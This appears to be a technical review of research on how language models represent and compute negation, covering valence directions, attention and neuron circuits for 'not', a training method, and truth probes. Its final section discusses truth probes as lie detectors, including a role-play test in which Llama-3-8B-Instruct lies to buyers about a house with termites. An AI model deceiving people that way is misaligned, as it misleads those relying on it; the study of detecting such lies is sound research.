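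The change of sign is therefore better established than the size of the shift. Most words end up on the other side of zero, which is evidence against the idea that negation only removes valence, but it doesn't show whether "not" reverses valence fully or partly.

The test also lacks a comparison with affirmative sentences. The valence of "doubt" might change between layers 1 and 10 in "They doubt it" as well, and only the difference between the affirmative and negated sentences would isolate the effect of negation. Comparing layers is also difficult because activations tend to grow as each layer adds its output, and later layers may represent valence along a slightly different direction.

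The 27 examples are not a random sample. Even if they were, 26 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81 to nearly 100 per cent. There are also too few examples to compare positive words with negative ones, "not" with "never", or "good" with "excellent". The experiment did not alter the valence at a negated word to see whether the model's continuation changed. However, the 2023 version mentions individual neurons that respond to combinations such as "hesitate" after a negation, which suggests that the feed-forward networks take part in the reversal.

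### Reversal and weakening in people

For many phrases, full reversal would be wrong. When Socher and colleagues, who introduced the Treebank in 2013, tested their own models on negation, they required a positive sentence to become negative when negated, but a negative sentence only to become less negative, because a film that is "not terrible" need not be good. Their best model, a neural network that combines words along the sentence's grammatical tree, met the first standard in 71 per cent of cases and the second in 82 per cent.

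The sign test in GPT-2 is stricter than this for negative words, but its examples may be easier. "You never fail" is strong praise, so a full reversal is appropriate. "The film was not bad" better tests whether a model weakens valence as well as reversing it.

*An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (Zhu et al., 2014) used the Treebank's phrase ratings to compare phrases with and without a negation word. Two simple rules were common at the time, reversing the sentiment and shifting it by a fixed amount towards the opposite valence, and both predicted the ratings poorly. Predictions improved when the effect could differ between negation words, and improved again when the model also took the content of the negated phrase into account. A single number for the strength of "not" is therefore too simple to describe even human ratings.

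In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024), Zuanazzi and colleagues studied the same question in people's behaviour and brain activity. Participants read phrases with "not" and "really" before adjectives such as "good" and "bad". They first interpreted a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then their interpretation moved towards the opposite meaning without reaching it.

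The brain recordings used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by neural activity. A classifier was used to identify the adjective's meaning from these recordings, much as a linear probe does from a model's activations. If the brain represented "not bad" as "good", the classifier should have systematically misclassified negated phrases and scored below chance. Within 600 milliseconds of the adjective, it scored above chance on negated phrases but lower than on affirmative ones, so negation weakened the representation in that period without inverting it.

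In GPT-2, by contrast, the projection at the negated word usually crosses zero. The two results are only partly comparable, because layers are not moments in time and a later brain response might look different. But the brain study includes an affirmative comparison, which the GPT-2 test lacks.

### Valence in newer models

Newer models still represent valence in a form that linear probes can read. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained twelve kinds of classifier on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On three sets of film reviews, the best classifiers reached about 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, and two of the three best kinds were linear. The last token was not always the best place to read valence. These scores are weak evidence of how well the probes handle negation, since a probe can reach 90 per cent while failing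 on many of the negated phrases.

A single direction also leaves out much of how a model represents sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write matched texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome appeared in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including specialists and children. They ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then subtracted the activation for each negative text from the activation for its positive counterpart.

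The average difference pointed in nearly the same direction across tones and audiences, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98 on events left out of the fitting. But removing this shared direction from individual differences left 83 to 91 per cent of their length. Both results can hold because averaging cancels what is specific to each pair of texts. For example, if a difference of length 1 has a projection of 0.44 onto the shared direction, removing that direction leaves a remainder of length 0.90.

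Some of the remainder reflects the wording of a particular event, but some depends systematically on tone and audience. Du and colleagues identified the tone or audience of unseen texts from the remainders better than chance. When they removed three dimensions associated with tone or audience, their measures of this structure fell to 46–64 per cent of their original level. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They also steered Llama with the tone directions. A GPT-4o judge chose the steered text for its tone in 93 per cent of comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested valence.

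Negation is not one of the tones in the study, but the result is relevant to it. "Not good" is both more restrained and less negative than "bad", so the difference between the activations for the two phrases may partly reflect tone. A test of negation would have to separate tone from valence.

The ablations by Khan and colleagues show how hard it is to judge whether a model relies on such directions. Removing the emotion directions in full lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points in both Qwen models, while removing random spaces of the same dimension lowered it by less than one. But in the smaller model, the emotion directions held 4.7 per cent of the activations' squared length and the random ones 0.8 per cent. Scaling down the removal to match makes the comparison fairer, and produced the loss of one to two points beyond random removals described earlier. On Treebank sentences,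 the extra loss was only about 0.6 points, and none of those results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is far less than the 38 points that Pythia lost, but the interventions differ. Khan and colleagues changed one layer, so later layers could still recover valence from the rest of the activation. The Pythia experiment removed a direction at every layer, and that direction had been chosen for its effect on the output.

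### Writing the opposite sentiment

The closest recent experiment to a new negation test examined how models rewrite a sentence with the opposite sentiment. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) tested three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B. They used prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and measured how strongly the model prefers a word like "bad" to the original "good".

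In GPT-2, two processes compete. Two heads in layer 10 attend to "good" and make the model more likely to repeat it. A head in layer 7 carries information from the label "Negative" to the end of the prompt, where the feed-forward networks in layers 8 and 9 help make a negative word more likely. The label is therefore a source of negative valence that doesn't depend on reversing "good". Pythia and Llama show a similar competition, although attention appears to contribute more to changing the valence.

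Nguyen and colleagues could control the outcome by multiplying what a head reads from one token. Strengthening what the layer-7 head reads from the label raised GPT-2's success at rewriting Treebank sentences from under 50 to over 90 per cent, while changing the amount of editing by less than 10 per cent. Multiplying what one of the layer-10 heads reads from "good" by a negative number also made the model favour opposite words. That resembles a reversal of valence, but the head may also carry the word's identity, and making "good" less likely would be enough to widen the gap between "bad" and "good".

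In a second version of the task, the prompt ends with "This movie is not", so the right continuation is "good". Most of the important heads have the opposite effect in this version. A layer-10 head that hindered the first task helps here, because repeating the original word is correct. GPT-2 can therefore write "not good" as a criticism by copying "good" after "not", without first representing the whole phrase as negative.

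## How do language models compute the effect of "not"?

The word "not" changes a language model's activations in much the same way whatever the statement is about, and later layers then compute how the negation affects the answer. The evidence comes mainly from factual prompts, where "not" should change the answer rather than the valence of a word. Zhou and colleagues used sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In both studies, models often gave an answer that "not" rules out, even though the word had affected their internal computation.

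### The older claim that models ignore negation

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze reported that BERT and similar models made nearly the same predictions with and without negation. For example, "fly" was a likely ending for both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". Many researchers concluded that the models ignored "not".

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected that "Birds cannot fly" is reasonable to write about ostriches, or in a dialogue where the next speaker disagrees. A model given only that sentence can't determine which kind of text it comes from. They therefore supplied context, such as "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to". They chose the disliked activity separately for each sentence and model. In the hardest version, this activity was the model's top prediction for completing "Jessica is a printer and she likes to".

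The best model, a RoBERTa model further trained on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the activity in about 8 per cent of negated cases and 52 per cent of affirmative ones. The affirmative texts also had different wording ("tries to draw as often as possible"), so negation may not explain the whole gap. A BERT model with the same further training repeated its top prediction almost 40 per cent of the time, but repeated a less expected verb only about 2 per cent of the time. Negation affected its predictions, but often not enough to rule out a strongly expected verb.

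Generative models also had trouble with negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no better at negation than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. The 2026 study found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not".

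### A shift in the right direction that is often too small

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of affirmative and negated prompts. The affirmative prompt has "indeed" where the negated one has "not", so both have the same number of words. Each prompt has one correct answer, such as "frog" for "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "dog" for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

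They measured accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct answer gets a higher logit than the other one. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" raises the logit of "dog" relative to "frog" by any amount. If the logit of "frog" is 5 higher than that of "dog" in the affirmative prompt and 1 higher in the negated one, the model is sensitive to the negation but still gets the negated prompt wrong.

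The six models each have about 7 billion parameters and no instruction training. The last column shows accuracy on negated prompts after Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
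| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The high sensitivity makes guessing an unlikely explanation, although guessing between the two answers would also give 50 per cent. OLMo-2's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training before it recovered, which also suggests a bias towards the affirmative answer. Negated accuracy was still only 53 to 64 per cent when each prompt had several acceptable answers, so the choice of a single answer per prompt doesn't explain the errors either.

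A much smaller model shows the same gap between sensitivity and accuracy. In *Linking language model predictions to human behaviour on scalar implicatures*, Zinova, Arps and colleagues (2025) gave OPT-125m texts like "This student is intelligent. Put differently, this student is not". A stronger word such as "brilliant" would make sense next, but the model's top prediction repeated the first adjective in 30 per cent of cases. In a larger set of sentences, "not" lowered the logit of the repeated adjective at least 99 per cent of the time, but the stronger adjective overtook it in only about a third of cases.

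Zhou and colleagues disabled late attention by restricting the heads from a chosen layer onwards to the first token and the current one. Those two tokens already receive 64 to 80 per cent of the attention at the end of a prompt, so the change is less disruptive than it sounds. The improvement suggests that some late heads favour the affirmative answer regardless of whether the prompt contains "not", perhaps because "amphibian" and "frog" often occur together.

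These heads can account for only some of the errors. Disabling late attention removed 18 to 38 per cent of them, depending on the model. These figures are slightly too high, because the table gives the result for whichever starting layer worked best on those same prompts.

### Building a representation of "not a gas"

Zhou and colleagues then traced the successful part of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It starts when attention brings information about "not" to the negated word. They reduced the activations at the end of the negated phrase to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. By layer 4, the classifier was almost always right. This is good evidence that the presence of "not" is linearly readable at the negated word, but the classifier only has to distinguish "not" from "indeed", so it could succeed before the model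 had combined "not" with "gas".

The next important step happens around layer 14 of Llama's 32, where attention carries information to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy, so some of the heads that favour the wrong answer are around that layer.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the layer-14 attention contributes. The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into vocabulary scores as if it were the model's final activation. The attention output raised the score of "solid" for "not a gas" and of "inland" for "not located near the ocean". This supports their construction hypothesis, in which the model builds a representation of the whole negated phrase. They also found some suppression, with the output lowering the scores of "Europeans" and "europe" when the negated phrase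 concerned Europe.

Another language model searched the ten most promoted words in each of nine middle layers for words related to the negated phrase. It found at least one in more than 80 per cent of examples. A similar search of the most suppressed words found words related to the original concept in more than 30 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is generous, since one suitable word among up to ninety is enough. The labelling instructions even list "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Without a count for affirmative prompts, we also can't tell how often related words turn up by chance. The best support for construction is that the evidence peaks at layer 14, where disabling attention does the most damage.

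Feed-forward networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn the representation into possible answers. In a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one sparse-autoencoder feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". Zhou and colleagues checked about twenty examples by hand and found interpretable features like this one in eight of them.

### The middle layers of GPT-2

Research on GPT-2 small also points to the middle layers, but the details are hard to interpret. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates. They scored each pair by how much the probability of the same target word changes:

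score = log P(target | affirmative text) − log P(target | negated text).

They count a positive score as a failure, and by this standard GPT-2 fails on every sentence about capitals and about what people like. But the sentences in a pair differ only in the negation, so the target is presumably the same word in both, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of". A model that handles negation correctly should give "France" a lower probability in the negated sentence, which produces a positive score. On that reading, the average score of 2.04 for capitals is a success, because negation made the target about 7.7 times less likely.

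The same doubt applies to the interventions. When Al Mofael and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual heads with those from the affirmative sentence, the most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6 of 12. Ablating these heads raised the score on sentences about abilities. They interpret this as weaker sensitivity to negation, but it would be stronger sensitivity if a positive score is correct. On xNot360, a separate set of 360 more varied pairs, ablation lowered the score only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The study therefore gives some evidence that the middle layers play a role, but it doesn't support a particular account of what the heads do.

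### One direction for the presence of "not"

Yoon and colleagues used more varied prompts and larger models. They took questions from six existing test sets, covering facts, reasoning about fictional worlds, and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After filtering, they had 105,048 examples. For each model, they considered only the questions it answered correctly without the negation, and counted how often it gave the same answer with the negation.

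Every model often repeated its answer: Gemma 3-27B in 37.4 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7 per cent, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0 per cent and Llama 3.1-8B in 71.1 per cent. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. The comparison between models is rough because each has its own set of correctly answered questions. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own, but in a check on Gemma's answers it agreed with people 98 per cent of the time about what counted as a repetition.

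To study how Gemma 3-12B processes "not" when it does so successfully, Yoon and colleagues focused on questions where the model gave a suitable alternative. They replaced the information that attention carries between particular words with the information from the matching prompt, then measured how much of the change in preference between the two answers this undid.

Very little of the effect goes directly from "not" to the end of the prompt. Replacing the information sent along that path undid only 1.3 per cent of the change. More of the effect goes through words such as "the capital of". Replacing what these words receive from "not" in layers 8 to 11 undid 15.1 per cent of the change, and replacing what they pass to the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25 undid 21.9 per cent. These percentages come from separate experiments, so they suggest a route but don't prove that the same information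 travels the whole way. As in Llama, information about "not" reaches the words it modifies before it reaches the end of the prompt.

Adding "not" to a question shifts the activation at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question is about. At layer 22, the average cosine between an individual shift and the mean shift was 0.853. The shifts still differ between questions. A shift with that cosine has a component at right angles to the mean that is about 52 per cent as long as the shift itself. Some of the common direction may come from the extra word rather than from negation, because the original questions have no neutral word such as "indeed" in the same place.

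Subtracting the mean shift tests whether this direction affects the answer. In Gemma 3-12B, it restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. The results for other models are less convincing. In a comparison at one chosen layer per model, subtraction raised the share of original answers as follows:

- Gemma 3-12B: from 4.6 to 41.8 per cent
- Gemma 3-4B: from 13.8 to 40.1 per cent
- Qwen3.5-9B: from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent
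- Llama 3.1-8B: from 19.6 to 19.7 per cent

The choice of layer partly explains Llama's weak result. In a later experiment at layer 14, repeating the subtraction at each generated token undid 21 per cent of the change in preference in Llama, compared with 5 per cent in Qwen at its chosen layer. The evidence that a single direction controls negation is therefore good for Gemma, moderate for Llama and poor for Qwen.

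The Gemma result shows how a model can represent the presence of "not" linearly even though the effect of "not" isn't linear. Subtracting one fixed vector can restore the answer "Madrid" in a question about Spain and "blue" in a question about a shirt, so the vector can't simply contain the answer. It works more like the switch suggested earlier, and later layers determine the result from the rest of the prompt.

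### Suppressing "Madrid" and promoting "Paris"

After this point, Yoon and colleagues found three changes in Gemma 3-12B. Some attention heads read less from the words that identify the original answer, such as "Spain". In successful cases, one layer-31 head's attention to these words fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent. Other heads read more from words such as "the capital of", which support cities in general as answers. Neurons in the feed-forward networks then favour particular cities, such as Paris.

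Yoon and colleagues tested these components by resetting them to the values they had for the question without "not". Resetting five heads undid 21.4 per cent of the change in preference, compared with 2.1 per cent for random heads. Resetting 256 neurons undid 24.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random neurons. Resetting the heads and neurons together undid 35.2 per cent.

They also linked the components to the shared direction. On factual questions, subtracting the direction restored the original answer in 56.6 per cent of cases. When they also held the selected heads and neurons at their usual values for the negated question, the rate fell to 17.4 per cent. Much of the direction's effect on the answer therefore passes through these components.

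The division between suppressing heads and promoting neurons is less clear in the results than in the description. Resetting only what the layer-31 head reads from words like "Spain" undid just 0.8 per cent of the change. The 256 neurons were selected for favouring the alternative, but at least when amplified, they work mainly by suppressing the original answer. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on these neurons, the alternative's lead grew only because the original answer became much less likely, while the alternative itself became slightly less likely.

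### Why the original answer survives, and a training remedy

When Gemma fails and repeats its original answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. In these failures, the layer-31 head's attention to the answer words fell only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. Doubling the effect of negation on the 256 neurons stopped the repetition in about 41 per cent of the failures that Yoon and colleagues tested.

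Models also repeat an answer more often when they were initially confident in it. Yoon and colleagues measured how much the selected heads supported the original answer, and found that the support was no stronger in failures than in successes in any of the four models. This is evidence against the explanation that models fail because they retrieve the original answer more strongly. The researchers can reverse some failures, but they don't yet know why the correction was too weak.

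Their remedy, adaptive logit inversion training, enlarges the change that the model already makes. For each question, it sets the target logits to

target = original + β × (negated − original),

where "original" and "negated" are the model's logits for the two versions of the question. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 without "not" and 8 with it, while "Paris", the runner-up, rises from 6 to 7. "Madrid" still wins the negated question by 1. The method increases β until an alternative leads by as much as "Madrid" originally did, which is 4. This takes β = 8/3 and gives targets of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". A more confident original answer therefore calls for a larger lead in the opposite direction. A second part of the training penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

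Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and compared the result with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative answer, unlikelihood training makes the original answer less probable, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original.

| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other test sets | New answer of the right kind, PopQA | Diversity of answers, PopQA |
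|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Adaptive logit inversion | 96.6% | 85.0% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 89.4% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 100% | 99.2% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one for that kind of question. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave almost the same answer every time, while the last two methods often produced answers of the wrong kind. Adaptive logit inversion avoided both problems, and average performance on general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7 per cent.

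The new training did not remove the model's preference for certain answers. When the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions, the share of answers that changed rose only from 34.2 to 40.2 per cent. For the remaining questions, it rose from 53.2 to 67.1 per cent. Both final rates are well below the overall figures in the table, but a simple average over the same questions would fall between the two. The breakdown must therefore use a different sample or weighting, or contain an error.

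### Is the alternative built or a default?

Zhou and colleagues think models compute the alternative from the phrase after "not". Yoon and colleagues think Gemma suppresses the original answer and gives a default answer of the same kind. They used distributed alignment search to find one subspace that affects the kind of answer and others that affect the choice among answers of that kind. Negation had little effect on the activation in the first subspace. In each of the other subspaces, it pushed the activation in a similar direction even when the original answers differed, and this direction favoured the model's most common answer to negated questions.

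Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. "Not a gas" leaves few states of matter, so the negated phrase largely determines the answer. "Not the capital of Spain" allows any other city, so a model can correctly answer "Paris" for every country except France.

A default answer would also be correct for many of the prompts that Zhou and colleagues used. "Dog" is a good answer for an animal that is not an amphibian, one that cannot fly and one that does not live in water. The intermediate words are better evidence for construction, because "inland" is the opposite of "near the ocean" and an unlikely default for places in general. "America" for "not in Asia" is weaker evidence, since a model might produce "America" whichever continent the prompt excludes.

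In 42 of 44 comparisons across models and test sets, repetition was more common when the original answer was also the model's default, meaning its usual answer to negated questions. But a model may also be confident in an answer it gives often, and confidence is also associated with repetition, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of defaults from that of confidence.

A better test would keep the kind of answer fixed and rule out the default answer. For example, a model that usually answers "dog" for animals could be given "An animal that is not a mammal is a". If it builds the alternative from the negated phrase, it should switch to something like "lizard". If it relies on a default, "dog" should remain likely. For now, it seems plausible that models do both, and use the negated phrase most when it has a familiar opposite.

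The studies also differ on how important suppression is, but their methods are not equally good at detecting it. Zhou and colleagues looked for words whose scores attention lowers in the negated prompt. A head that stops attending to "Spain" no longer raises the score of "Madrid", without necessarily lowering it, so their search could miss this kind of suppression.

### Would anyone ask what is not the capital of Spain?

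The repetition rates would be more worrying if the questions were more natural. The data include "What is not the capital of Spain?", which people rarely ask, and the even stranger "What is never the capital of India?" Yoon and colleagues removed 17 per cent of their original examples, but the filter checked grammar, ambiguity and what the negation applied to, with explicit instructions not to reject a question for being unusual.

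Someone who hears such a question might reasonably take "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". This would be most tempting when the answer is well known, which is also when the models repeat themselves most. Yoon and colleagues did not ask people the questions, so the models' rate cannot be compared with a human one. Gubelmann and Handschuh made a similar objection about "Birds cannot fly".

Still, "Madrid" is a wrong answer to the question as written, and a model could point out a possible mistake in the question. Odd wording also can't explain every failure. One of the four wordings that Zhou and colleagues used, "What is an animal that is not an amphibian?", is an ordinary question, although they don't give its results separately. Errors on prohibitions would matter more in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites an audit by Elkins and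 Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions in 77 per cent of cases with simple negation.

Asking the same models to "name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would be a simple check. If they stopped repeating "Madrid", the high failure rates would mostly be due to the odd wording. The evidence about what happens inside Gemma depends less on the wording, because most of it comes from cases where the model did give a suitable alternative.

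## Why do truth probes fail on negated statements?

Truth probes fail on negated statements mainly when researchers train them only on affirmative ones. "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is false, but the claim it negates is true. In an affirmative sentence such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence and the claim have the same truth value. Many models appear to represent both truth values, and a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two.

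A truth probe learns to tell true statements from false ones. Researchers hope to use such probes as lie detectors that show when a model writes something false despite having the right information. Negation is a good test of a truth probe because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but keeps its topic and nearly all its words. A probe that has only learned how well "Madrid" goes with "Spain" will wrongly label "Madrid is not in Spain" as true.

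### A lie detector and its first failure

Azaria and Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023, which *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes as a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on activations from OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B, at five depths from the middle layer to the last. To check that it had learned more than facts about particular topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. It was highly accurate, which suggested that the models represented whether statements were true.

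The classifier was trained only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann concluded the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that better training data largely fixed the problem. A linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on both kinds of statement about other topics. A probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. The result left open whether the models had one general truth direction or whether the mixed training had combined separate directions for affirmative and negated statements.

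### Two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions, one of which is general. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

*a* ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·*p*·t_P.

τ is the truth of the statement (+1 for true, −1 for false) and *p* is its polarity (+1 for affirmative, −1 for negated). The vector μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity, so it includes any effect of "not" that is the same for every statement. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

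Suppose μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). The scores in the table are sums of products, as in the earlier examples.

| Statement | τ | *p* | Activation | Score on t_G + t_P | Score on t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

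A probe trained on the first two rows only has to separate (1, 1) from (−1, −1). The direction (1, 1), which is t_G + t_P, separates them by the widest margin. Both negated statements score 0 on it, so the probe can't separate the true one from the false one.

Training on all four rows removes t_P. The average activation is (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones, so the difference-in-means vector is (2, 0), which has the same direction as t_G. The t_P component cancels completely only if affirmative and negated statements are equally common. With three affirmative statements for every negated one, the vector would be (2, 1), which still ranks the negated statements correctly but separates them less well.

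When a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, its accuracy on negated ones also depends on the lengths of t_G and t_P. The probe gives a true negated statement a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|² and a false one the opposite score. With t_P = (0, 2), the probe's direction is (1, 2), so "Paris is not in Spain" scores −3 and "Paris is not in France" scores +3, and the probe misclassifies every negated statement. If t_G is the longer vector, the probe classifies negated statements correctly.

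### How well the general direction works

Bürger and colleagues tested this account on six topics, such as the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, with 164 to 1,496 affirmative statements on each. They also negated every statement. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, taking its activations at the final full stop after layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart.

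Separation was measured with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. On topics left out of the fitting, t_G scored close to 1 for both polarities. The other direction, t_P, scored close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts. The same pattern appeared in the base version of Llama-3-8B and in the chat versions of Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B.

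The directions t_G and t_P capture most of the truth-related variation in the activations, but little of the total variation. When Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and for false statements in each dataset, the first two principal components explained over 60 per cent of the variance. These components had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with t_G and t_P. They explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in the individual activations.

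A truth probe can also learn features specific to a single topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, they could still find a direction that separated true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. A training set therefore needs both affirmative and negated statements on several topics.

They turned t_G into a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It combines the scores on t_G and on a separate polarity direction, because negated statements need a slightly different threshold. They compared it with three other methods, including contrast-consistent search, which learns from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. All four learned from simple affirmative and negated statements.

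The comparison tested how well the methods classified statements about new topics. It also tested how well they told Llama-3-8B-Instruct's lies from its honest replies when it played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites.

| Method | Accuracy, new topics | Accuracy, role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
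| Difference-in-means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression was as good as TTPD, so the balanced training data mattered more than the method. TTPD did much better than logistic regression in the role-play, but that test covered only 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies, sorted by hand by one of the researchers. Almost all the honest replies came from scenarios without a reason to lie, so a detector could do well by recognising whether there was an incentive to lie. The model was honest despite an incentive only six times, and TTPD classified 82 per cent of those replies correctly on average.

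A probe with a good direction can still fail if its threshold is wrong. TTPD misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false, even though t_G separated true from false statements perfectly.

Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on either direction, so their results show that truth can be read from the model but not that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark provide some evidence that models do use it, having found that difference-in-means directions for truth strongly affected the model's output.

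### What t_P may represent

The product τ·*p*, which t_P tracks, is the truth value the claim would have without the "not". For "Paris is not in Spain" it is −1, because "Paris is in Spain" is false. To get the truth of the whole sentence, a model has to combine this value with the polarity, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem from earlier.

Alternatively, t_P may represent how well the words go together, which is simpler than whether the claim is true. "Paris" and "France" often occur in the same texts, so they go together even when a statement has "not" between them.

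Number comparisons offer some evidence for this simpler reading. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not along t_P. They suggest that the model does not treat these statements as either affirmative or negated. But "fifty-one" and "sixty-seven" may instead go together equally well in true and false comparisons, which would leave t_P with nothing to represent.

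Negated comparisons could help decide between these explanations. "Fifty-one is not larger than sixty-seven" clearly has a polarity, so t_P should separate true from false in such comparisons if Bürger and colleagues are right. If t_P represents word association, it should still fail to separate them.

### Is the fault in the model or in the layer?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the models are at fault and not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, using the same six topics and eight Llama models. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded rose with the general capability of the model:

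- Llama-2-7B, base and chat: none
- Llama-2-13B, base and chat: four
- Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct: four
- Llama-3.1-70B, base: five
- Llama-3.1-70B, instruct: all six

In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that weak models lack a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method. As a control, they trained probes on the activations of a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so probes can't create a truth direction by themselves.

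However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe that scores 0.55 would be of little use. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail even in a model that has a general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues found such a direction in Llama-2-13B-chat, a model in which Bao and colleagues count two topics as failures. The comparison is better evidence of the relative lengths of t_G and t_P at the chosen layer than of whether t_G exists.

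Whether a truth probe fails on negated statements depends heavily on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they got nearly all of them backwards. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked well on both.

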